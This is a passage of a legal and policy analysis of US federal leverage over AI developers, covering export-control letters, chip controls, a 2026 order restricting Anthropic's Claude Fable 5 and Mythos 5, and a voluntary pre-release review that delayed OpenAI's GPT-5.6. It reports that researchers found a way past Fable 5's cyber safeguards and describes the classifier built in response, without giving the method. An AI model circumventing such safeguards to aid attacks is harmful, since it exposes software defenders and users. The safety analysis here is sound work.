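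A policy statement cannot displace state law by itself, because it binds nobody. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, and a regulation can override state law if Congress gave the agency that power. In a policy statement, the FTC can argue only that its statute already overrides the state law, and a court will decide that for itself.

In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court considered a similar claim. Diana Levine lost her forearm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a dangerous way, and she sued the manufacturer in Vermont over the drug's warning label. The FDA had declared in the introduction to its 2006 labelling rule that such lawsuits conflicted with federal law. The justices gave the declaration no weight, partly because the agency had not let states or the public comment on it and had reversed its long-held position. Levine kept her award of about $6.7 million.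 *Loper Bright* has since made it even harder for an agency to rely on its own reading of the law.

In 1989 the FTC issued a legislative rule against state restrictions on opticians and optometrists. The D.C. Circuit struck it down in *California State Board of Optometry v. FTC* (1990), holding that Congress had not clearly given the agency power over states acting as lawmakers. A policy statement would have a weaker legal basis than that rule had.

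The government's best argument would be that a developer cannot obey both state and federal law. If a state required a lender's model to change accurate predictions to equalise approval rates, the FTC could call the changed predictions deceptive. But the developer could avoid deceiving anyone by telling the lender about the adjustment. The argument barely applies to SB 53, which requires developers to publish and follow their safety plans but does not regulate the model's answers.

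The order may still influence states through lawsuits and money. Polis signed Colorado's repeal seventeen days after the court blocked the old act in a case that the Justice Department had joined. Legislators had postponed the act in August 2025, before the order, and industry had long opposed it, so federal pressure probably hastened a retreat that had begun without it. Texas Governor Greg Abbott had considered a possible federal ban on enforcing state AI laws when he signed his state's act in June 2025. In his message, published by the Office of the Texas Governor, he gave uncertainty about what "federal law may ultimately say" as his reason for signing.

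## Export-control letters and guidance, from chips in 2022 to two AI models in 2026

The federal government has much more direct power over what AI companies export than over what states require of them. The Commerce Department often uses that power by sending is-informed letters, which bind their recipients and so are not guidance. The letters still affect how companies respond to guidance, because a developer that declines a voluntary request knows that the same officials could send it a letter next.

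### How an is-informed letter works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It publishes most of its controls in a list of products and technologies that need a licence for export to particular countries. Several sections of the regulations also let it impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before introducing broader public restrictions.

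BIS first decides that certain exports carry an unacceptable risk, such as helping a foreign military. It then writes to the company, naming the product and the destinations or customers, and the company needs a licence for those exports until BIS sends another letter. The company can apply for a licence or stop exporting. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but do not have to approve a letter. BIS does not publish the letters, so competitors and customers usually hear of one only if the recipient discloses it or somebody leaks it.

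A company that disobeys risks criminal fines of up to $1 million per violation, and individuals risk up to twenty years in prison. Before adjustment for inflation, the civil penalty is $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If a developer kept serving 1,000 foreign customers and BIS counted each as one violation, the civil penalties alone could reach $300 million.

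Most of the legal challenges that work against guidance fail against a letter. In the 2018 act, Congress exempted export-control decisions from the APA's rulemaking procedure and judicial-review provisions. The recipient therefore cannot object that BIS skipped the APA's notice and comment, the objection power companies raised in *Appalachian Power*, or use the APA to have an arbitrary decision set aside. It may not be able to rely on *Loper Bright* either, because the Supreme Court based that ruling on the APA.

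A company can still argue that a letter violates the Constitution or exceeds the powers Congress gave the department. FedEx made both arguments against the export regulations in *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020), saying they were too onerous for a carrier handling millions of parcels. It lost, and in 2022 the D.C. Circuit held on appeal that a company making the second argument must show that the department plainly exceeded its authority, which is harder than showing that it misread the statute.

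### Chips: letters, a rule and a press release

On 26 August 2022 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China and Russia its A100 and H100 chips, then the leading hardware for training AI models. AMD received a similar notice about its MI250 chip. Five days later Nvidia warned investors that the requirement put about $400 million of that quarter's sales at risk. On 7 October BIS issued a public regulation covering any chip above certain limits on computing power and connection speed.

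The regulation applied equally to competitors, who could see from it what they could still sell. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which exchanged data with other chips at a speed below the limit. After BIS tightened the limits in October 2023, Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below them.

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments, and later recorded a charge of $4.5 billion. It had designed the chip to comply with the published rule, but a letter can restrict a product that the rule allows. A company that invests based on a regulation therefore runs some of the same risk as one that invests based on guidance.

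The president can also use a licence requirement to bargain. In August 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could get licences to sell the H20 in China if it paid the government 15 per cent of the revenue. In December he set a rate of 25 per cent for the more powerful H200. An article in Lawfare calls this policy illegal. The 2018 act forbids BIS from charging a fee for considering a licence application.

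BIS dropped its most ambitious AI regulation by announcement. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in its last week, limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy and required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models. Companies were due to comply with most of it from 15 May 2025. On 13 May, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Thirteen months later, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) still described this as a policy of non-enforcement.

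Under *State Farm*, most agencies would have had to defend their reasons for such a repeal in court. The APA exemption frees BIS from that duty, so BIS can repeal an export rule almost as quickly as it can withdraw guidance, even though the rule binds companies while it is in force.

On the same day, BIS issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend AI chips. BIS first announced in its press release that using these chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls, but soon changed this to a warning about the risks of using them. The guidance relied on a regulation that forbids anyone to use or trade in a product knowing that somebody broke the export rules to make or supply it. BIS thought this regulation likely covered Huawei's chips, because their makers probably needed a licence for the American technology involved and did not have one.

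The softer wording was more accurate, since guidance cannot outlaw a chip. But a company that had read the guidance would struggle to claim later that it did not know about the suspected violation. The guidance increased q, the chance of losing an enforcement case, without adding a duty. China's commerce ministry responded that anyone who helped carry out the American measure might be breaking Chinese law, so a firm with business in both countries faced a risk whether or not it followed the guidance.

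### Three letters to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against that use and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners who used it for defence. A week earlier, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary pre-release review of such models. Reuters, in a report carried by Dawn, cited a person close to Anthropic as saying that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

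At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report that News Times reprinted as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, but gave no evidence.

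The term "foreign person" includes people in the United States who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, so the order covered some of Anthropic's staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and that night it switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic could have applied for a licence, but its chances were poor. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* sets a "presumption of denial" for applications under the regulation that Lutnick cited. The company negotiated instead, sending technical staff to the Commerce Department on 15 June.

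On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to the organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees. He could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained blocked.

The third letter, dated 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. In *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Baran (2026) reports that Lutnick cited a new risk evaluation and several commitments by the company. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for releasing these and future models, and to report malicious activity. DW reported that Lutnick could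 restore the restrictions if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

### The disputed weakness

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, described the result as making a cyber weapon operable and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported an official's claim that the administration had tried to get the company to pause the release. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes another official as saying the government had used export controls only as "a last resort after begging them for hours".

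Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying the demonstration it had reviewed revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, but every other model the company tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. According to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, the company also denied that officials had genuinely asked for its cooperation and said they had given it a ninety-minute ultimatum.

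The government did not publish evidence that would let outsiders decide between these accounts. Kessler told Congress that the government had made its own assessment, and referred to CAISI's role in evaluating models. But Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This makes the emergency harder to understand, although it is Anthropic's summary of the researchers' view, and strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap.

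Part of the disagreement was about which test to apply. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what adversaries can already do and controlling it because it has a sensitive capability at all. Anthropic's defence relied on the first test. The Safety Institute's draft on misuse also measures risk this way. If many models can find the same flaw, withdrawing one does little to stop an attacker. Hoefer's best argument for the second test is that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. Applying the second test consistently would require restricting the other models that could find the flaw, but the government reportedly had no plans to do so.

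The episode changed a model's behaviour. Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic made the change in less than three weeks and linked it to the government's intervention. Whether the change made anyone safer depends on the disputed facts, since blocking a method in Fable 5 achieves little if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere.

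### Whether using a model exports it

BIS can require a licence only for what the law treats as an export, a re-export or a transfer. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical, calling the legal basis "novel and uncertain". But Rozenshtein also doubts that remote use of a model is an export, so the two differ less than they first appear to. His case for the order is strongest if the government meant to control something narrower than remote use.

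| What Commerce might control | Whom this would affect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who handle them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who obtain them | The letter restricts whole models |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS has treated remote use of software as a service |

Under the export regulations, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States makes a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Letting an Indian engineer in San Francisco copy Fable 5's weights is probably a release, because the weights are the technology itself. A Canadian lawyer who asks Fable 5 to draft a contract receives the draft but not the weights.

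BIS's earlier positions support the lawyer. In 2016 it said that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. Its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 put remote use of cloud software outside the export rules, and Mayer Brown notes that all three were still on BIS's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access. The bill suggests legislators thought BIS lacked that power, although Congress sometimes legislates only to remove doubt.

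Commerce could reply that users can extract some of a model's technology through distillation, which means training another model on a very large number of its answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay counters that engineers can sometimes reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations exclude that version from deemed exports. This comparison is persuasive for foreigners in the United States. The deemed-export rule does not apply to users abroad, and for them the question is whether Anthropic sends the model when it sends only an answer.

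Rozenshtein offers the government another argument, that some of the models' answers might themselves count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build controlled tools for cyber attacks. This theory fits the danger better, but it would justify blocking every foreign user only if Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers, which was in dispute. The text of the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, a day after Rozenshtein's article, also counts against the theory. It restricted the two models as a whole and did not identify any controlled tools.

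Lutnick cited two provisions, and each raises further doubts. The regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets BIS require a licence for "specific exports" that might reach military intelligence users linked to listed countries, which include China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick applied it worldwide. Some breadth is reasonable, since a Chinese agent could open an account in Canada, but Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using this ground to restrict every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

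The statute, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), expressly allows Commerce to impose interim controls by "informing a person" that an export needs a licence, which strongly supports using a letter. But the U.S. Code limits this power to emerging and foundational technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process, which must "include a notice and comment period". The exemption from the APA does not remove this requirement, because Congress put the requirement in the export statute.

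In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), sent on 18 June, two Republican and two Democratic members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the required process, what standard he had used, and whether he had tested other companies' models against it. Kessler later testified that letters need no interagency review. That may be correct for the regulation, but it does not explain how Commerce could use the statute without first identifying the technology.

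The same section of the statute also bars controls on technology covered by certain exemptions in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions. Those exemptions protect "informational materials" such as books and films. Congress wrote this protection into the provision that Lutnick used, although the Harvard essay treats it as something the export regulations lack. No court has decided whether a model or its answers are informational materials, but if one ruled that they were, the provision could not support the order.

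These points make the order fairly defensible as applied to foreign staff who handled the weights, but doubtful for almost everyone else. A court might still have upheld it, because a challenger would have had to show that Commerce plainly exceeded its authority, and judges are often reluctant to overrule the government on national security.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court. It had the best claim to do so, but it wanted its models back quickly and was already fighting the Pentagon's supply chain designation in two courts. It could have argued that the letter was further retaliation for its criticism of the government. The APA exemption would not have barred that argument, which rests on the First Amendment. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's public celebration of the order might have helped show a motive. But retaliation would have been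 hard to prove, because the government had a specific report of a weakness and lifted the restrictions within three weeks.

A customer, Legion LegalTech of San Jose, California, sued instead. It makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and used Fable 5 in its platform. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada, and they lost access along with everyone else. On 23 June, Legion asked a federal court in Washington to annul the order, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

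Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export statute and the emergency-powers act and had violated the APA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion also said no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. The statutory exemption was an obstacle to the APA claim, though Legion could have replied that the exemption protects only actions the export statute authorises.

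The case ended before a judge decided any of this. Lutnick lifted the restrictions a week after Legion sued, and the company dropped its lawsuit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from its lawyers. Courts sometimes hear a dispute that is already over if it could easily recur and would again end too soon for a ruling. Lutnick's power to restore the restrictions might have helped Legion argue for this exception, but the company had little reason to pay for more litigation once its developers were working again. Commerce's claim that it can license the use of an AI model therefore remains untested in court.

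### Customers, foreign staff and rivals

Anthropic said the shutdown withdrew a model it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. American customers lost access too, although the letter did not cover them. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models. In an open letter, about 80 cybersecurity executives and experts objected that the order had taken the best models away from defenders while leaving similar ones available to everyone. They also warned that Chinese models with downloadable weights, which the US government cannot shut down by letter, were only months behind.

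Anthropic's foreign employees had to wait two weeks for permission to use Mythos 5. Rozenshtein pointed out that such a restriction could exclude some of the researchers best able to fix the weakness. He warned that a permanent restriction would make it much harder for American labs to recruit abroad.

The order did not bind Anthropic's American competitors, but it still limited their freedom to take its customers. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, as officials had requested. OpenAI had received no public order, but it had seen Commerce's order to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

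Foreign governments had reason to worry about depending on American models. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a nation relying on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, expected other countries to seek different suppliers or build their own models. These reactions came in the first weeks, and switching suppliers takes much longer.

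### The letter behind later requests

Executive Order 14409 ruled out mandatory licensing for frontier models. The R Street Institute argued that Lutnick imposed it anyway ten days later, with less process than the voluntary review. At the House hearing in July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's voluntary route.

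Such a remark can make a request binding in practice, as the earlier formula shows. Suppose the tests officials ask for would cost a developer $40 million, and an eighteen-day shutdown would cost it $500 million. If refusing the tests raises the chance of a letter forcing that shutdown from 1 to 10 per cent, refusal adds an expected cost of $45 million. That is more than the tests would cost, so the developer agrees to them even though BIS has not sent it a letter or threatened it by name.

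But the threat works only if cooperation makes a letter less likely. Suppose the developer thinks it has a 6 per cent chance of receiving one even if it runs the tests. Refusing then raises the risk by only four percentage points, an expected loss of $20 million, and the developer declines to test. This is a real possibility, because Anthropic had worked with the government on testing before the launch and still received a letter. To make the voluntary route attractive, officials would have to give companies some confidence that a model that passes the review will stay on the market.

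Anthropic's June commitments have stronger backing than the White House pledges of 2023. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious weaknesses, and staff and computing power for joint research. No statute requires any of this, but Lutnick tied the end of the restrictions to the company's cooperation and reserved the power to bring them back.

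Kessler's critics at the hearing wanted public rules instead. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies, and Keith Self, a Texas Republican, also questioned BIS's approach. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

As a middle course, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use an existing temporary category for newly controlled technology to publish the technical thresholds that concern it, so that every developer could tell whether its models met them. BIS did something similar for chips in 2022, when it followed its letters with a general rule within six weeks. Kessler said in July that he expected more rules on AI model releases, but he described Trump's voluntary framework as the current one.

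## June to September 2026: a voluntary review before release

Trump set up that framework through Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before Lutnick first wrote to Anthropic. By the end of June, OpenAI was holding back a finished model at the government's request.

### Section 3 of the order

In section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump gave the treasury, defense and homeland security secretaries sixty days to produce a benchmark and a framework. The benchmark is a classified process for measuring a model's cyber capabilities. The NSA director consults other officials and decides whether a model passes the threshold that makes it a "covered frontier model". Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask for that decision while still building a model, give the government access to a covered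 model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners". These partners get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait more than 30 days. For example, a developer that wants its partners to have a model for three weeks before a public launch on 1 October would give it to them on 10 September, and the government could have it from 11 August. The order doesn't limit how long partners can have a model before the public does. A draft from May had allowed the government up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

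Only cyber capabilities count towards the threshold. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The threshold is secret, so a developer has to ask whether its model meets it, whereas under Biden's order it could tell whether it had to report by counting its training operations.

Trump added in section 3(c) of the order that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as the source of a licensing power. But section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers, including Commerce's power over exports, so Lutnick did not break the order when he wrote to Anthropic. Section 5 also has the standard clause against lawsuits, so a developer could not sue to enforce section 3(c).

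### CAISI's testing agreements

The government already had a way to test unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, and that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the new administration's priorities. Counting OpenAI and Anthropic, CAISI then had agreements with five developers. Wang and colleagues had found no such agreement for Google or Microsoft at the end of 2024.

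CAISI tests models before and after release, and by May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply a version with weakened safeguards or none, so testers can see what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The announcement does not mention any power to delay a release.

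In the June order, Trump let the NSA decide which models to cover and gave NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only a consulting role. CISA, which shared responsibility for the benchmark, had lost a third of its staff, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. CAISI tested OpenAI's next model, which was ready before the framework was.

### The release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 with the government for about a month when the White House's cyber policy and science offices asked it to limit the launch. Officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

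Two days later OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* stated that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved it. If OpenAI needed approval, rather than only having to report the names, it could not freely choose its customers. OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected such tight limits. It objected publicly to making this process "the long-term default".

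OpenAI also had its own reasons for caution. In its tests, Sol, the strongest of the three versions, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, though it did not produce a complete attack on its own. OpenAI rated the model below its "critical" risk level but cited the uncertainty of such tests as a reason to release it in phases. The Information noted that Anthropic had given an earlier Mythos model only to selected partners in April. OpenAI might therefore have staggered the launch anyway, and the government's clearest contribution was to vet the partners and keep their number so small.

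CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). The changes could have been new safeguards, different answers or only a different launch plan.

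Unlike the company pledges of 2023, this informal request visibly delayed a release, or at least narrowed it for two weeks. It is much less clear whether the request also changed the model.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft. The next day officials went through the framework with more than ten companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Some attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details, according to Gao (2026) in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*.

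Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the framework's contents on 4 August, based on accounts from people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the 30 days, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. Various officials would take part in the review, and no single office would run it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were as close to release as possible. This makes the tests more realistic, but it also means that each day of review delays a finished product.

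The framework excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On risk alone this is backwards, because a check before release matters more for open models. A developer can switch off a closed model if somebody finds a dangerous flaw, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall weights once they are public. The exemption makes more sense politically, since Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had all opposed early restrictions on open models. It may not last, as officials told the companies that they were considering extending the framework to open models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

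The White House had not published the framework as of 10 September, CBS News reported. The benchmark and its threshold are classified, but the framework is not. On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the framework's text, the names of the participants and the legal basis. It sued the agencies on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records. They reached an agreement later in September, but by early November the government had declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

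This secrecy makes it hard to follow what happened after GPT-5.6. Altman expected the process to be "much smoother" for OpenAI's next model. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that new frontier models were already going through the review, but the government had named neither the participants nor the models. Outsiders therefore can't tell from official sources which later releases the government reviewed, or whether it has rewritten the framework since August.

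### The charge of de facto licensing

Adam Conner, who heads technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the review is voluntary "in name only". He conceded that no single step amounts to licensing, but argued that officials now set the standards for new models and decide who gets early access and when the public gets access. He added that the action against Anthropic is a warning to other developers of what may happen if they refuse. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wants much less regulation than Conner does, also called the review a "de facto licensing regime" and told Semafor that it could be more arbitrary than Biden's approach. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gao that a company cannot really refuse once the White House decides that its model is a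 national security risk.

One way to test the charge is to compare the GPT-5.6 release with an ordinary licensing system, such as the one for new drugs.

| Ordinary licensing | GPT-5.6 in June and July 2026 |
|---|---|
| The law forbids release without permission | No law did |
| A named agency decides | Several offices took part, with none publicly in charge |
| The applicant can read the criteria | The government had published none |
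| The agency can refuse | Nobody claimed a power to refuse, but Commerce could restrict access with an is-informed letter |
| The applicant can appeal | There was no formal decision to appeal against |

Conner is largely right about that release, because in practice OpenAI went through something close to a licensing process. It held back a finished product until officials were satisfied, and it knew they had a way to stop it if they were not.

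The charge is weaker as a description of a permanent system. Conner writes that the administration is punishing companies for not complying with its requests, but Anthropic denied that officials had genuinely sought its cooperation, and Lutnick's stated reason was the risk of military misuse. The evidence is also mainly one order and one 13-day delay. No developer is known to have suffered for declining the review, or to have been refused after completing it. Either would make Conner's case much stronger. The strongest evidence against it would be a developer launching a covered model without any review and hearing nothing more from Commerce.

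Whether or not the review amounts to a licence, it lacks the protections that usually come with one. A drug company seeking approval, for example, knows what evidence it needs and can challenge a refusal. Conner imagines officials choosing the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. He offers no evidence that officials have done anything similar, but nobody outside could detect it as long as the list of partners is secret. He also accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to set the conditions.

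### Why OpenAI agreed

The pressures that Parrillo found in older industries explain much of OpenAI's decision, though some explain it better than others. OpenAI needed no permit, but it behaved like a company whose product an official could delay, such as a carmaker waiting for an emissions certificate. It called the limited preview "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks".

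The threat of enforcement was also unusually vivid, because the letter to Anthropic had come only two weeks earlier. But the threat did not clearly justify giving up 13 days of sales. Suppose GPT-5.6 would earn the same amount every day after a broad launch and almost nothing during the preview. If defying the request risked an 18-day shutdown like Anthropic's, waiting would save more revenue than it lost only if the chance of a shutdown was above 13/18, or 72 per cent. But on 26 June OpenAI could not know that Anthropic's shutdown would end so soon, and if it feared a 60-day ban, a 22 per cent chance would be enough. A shutdown after launch would also do more harm than a delay before it, because customers would already have built products on the model.

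Officials had also been monitoring the model for a month, OpenAI's experts were in Washington, and both sides expected to repeat the process with the next model. OpenAI had reason to stay on good terms with officials, as a bank does with examiners who work on its premises. It also had other government business, including a contract to supply AI for the Defense Department's classified systems.

There is least evidence for the influence of compliance staff. Altman negotiated with cabinet secretaries himself, so the decision hardly rested with a junior officer treating a bulletin as law. Compliance staff may matter more as the review becomes routine. In June, the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) was already advising developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

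None of this proves that the letter to Anthropic caused OpenAI's decision. Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the letter. The company may have been willing to delay anyway, and the letter may only have made it accept stricter terms.

### The administration's reply and the benefits of early review

A White House official rejected the phrase "green light". "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies". The official also said that Trump's order bars mandatory licensing, which is a stronger claim than section 3(c) supports. The official was legally right about OpenAI, which could have launched on 26 June without breaking any known order, but did not address what would probably have happened if it had.

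The administration's better argument is that early review has benefits. Government testers know things about foreign hackers that a company does not, and a flaw is much easier to fix before millions of people are using the model. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent in 2025 had already shown OpenAI the value of such tests. Trusted partners can use a new model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software before criminals get the same tool. A developer that is later sued can also cite the review as evidence of care. Altman called government testing good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick".

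The process was fairly quick for GPT-5.6, but outsiders cannot judge whether it was fair. OpenAI complained that the limits kept the best tools from people who defend computer systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that participants may face more probing questions about how they built and tested a model, and that collecting these details in federal systems could attract attackers.

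Large companies probably gain the most. They helped to shape the framework and know what it contains, while a smaller developer may not know enough to decide whether to join. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that open-source developers were largely absent from the August briefing and that groups on both the left and the right wanted the text published. For a company with staff in Washington, a review that rivals do not understand may be worth a short delay.

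### Why the review is hard to challenge

Challengers have no text to show a judge, unlike the companies in *Appalachian Power* and *General Electric*. Protect Democracy wrote in its complaint that courts "cannot review action they cannot identify". Its lawsuit could produce the documents, but a win would not settle whether the review is lawful, which would require another case.

Even with the text, a challenger would struggle to show final agency action. Unlike the Army Corps' finding in *Hawkes*, the NSA's designation of a covered frontier model takes no legal protection away from the developer, and the order attaches no duty to the designation. The government would also quote its own statement that release decisions belong to the companies. Judge Lin's ruling on Hegseth's post helps challengers somewhat, but the post was a public command, whereas OpenAI received a request and described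 its response as voluntary.

OpenAI's consent is a second obstacle to a lawsuit. The company has the best evidence of what officials asked for and probably suffered the largest loss, but it has little reason to sue because it agreed to the limits and will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model.

Customers and competitors have more reason to sue but a weaker claim to standing. A small security company, for example, might have lost a contract because a rival was among the 20 partners and it was not. It could trace its loss to the government more easily than the social media users in *Murthy* could, since OpenAI announced that it was limiting access at the government's request. But the limits ended after 13 days, so to get a court order against future reviews, the company would have to show that officials were likely to shut it out again. That would be hard to show because the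 company does not know how officials choose partners or which models are under review.

A challenger could instead argue that officials coerced OpenAI, relying on the First Amendment as the NRA did in *Vullo*. It would first have to prove a threat, meaning that a reasonable developer would have understood the request as "agree or we will act against you". Lutnick's call to Altman would be important evidence, because Lutnick had signed the letter to Anthropic twelve days earlier and could have signed another. But if he only asked whether the tests were complete, a judge might see only persuasion by a powerful official.

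It would also have to show that the officials were targeting speech, and courts have not settled whether releasing an AI model counts as speech. The outcome could depend heavily on what Altman's "many changes" were. The claim would probably fail if officials wanted stronger safeguards against cyber attacks, but it would be strong if they made the launch depend on how GPT-5.6 answers questions about politics.

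Finally, the challenger would have to show that the threat made a difference. Altman's statement on social media that OpenAI had been planning an open launch would help the challenger, but the government could point to the company's own argument for a phased release. A developer would have the clearest case if it refused a request in writing, received an export-control letter soon afterwards and could show that the refusal was the reason, but it would have to risk losing its product to get that evidence.

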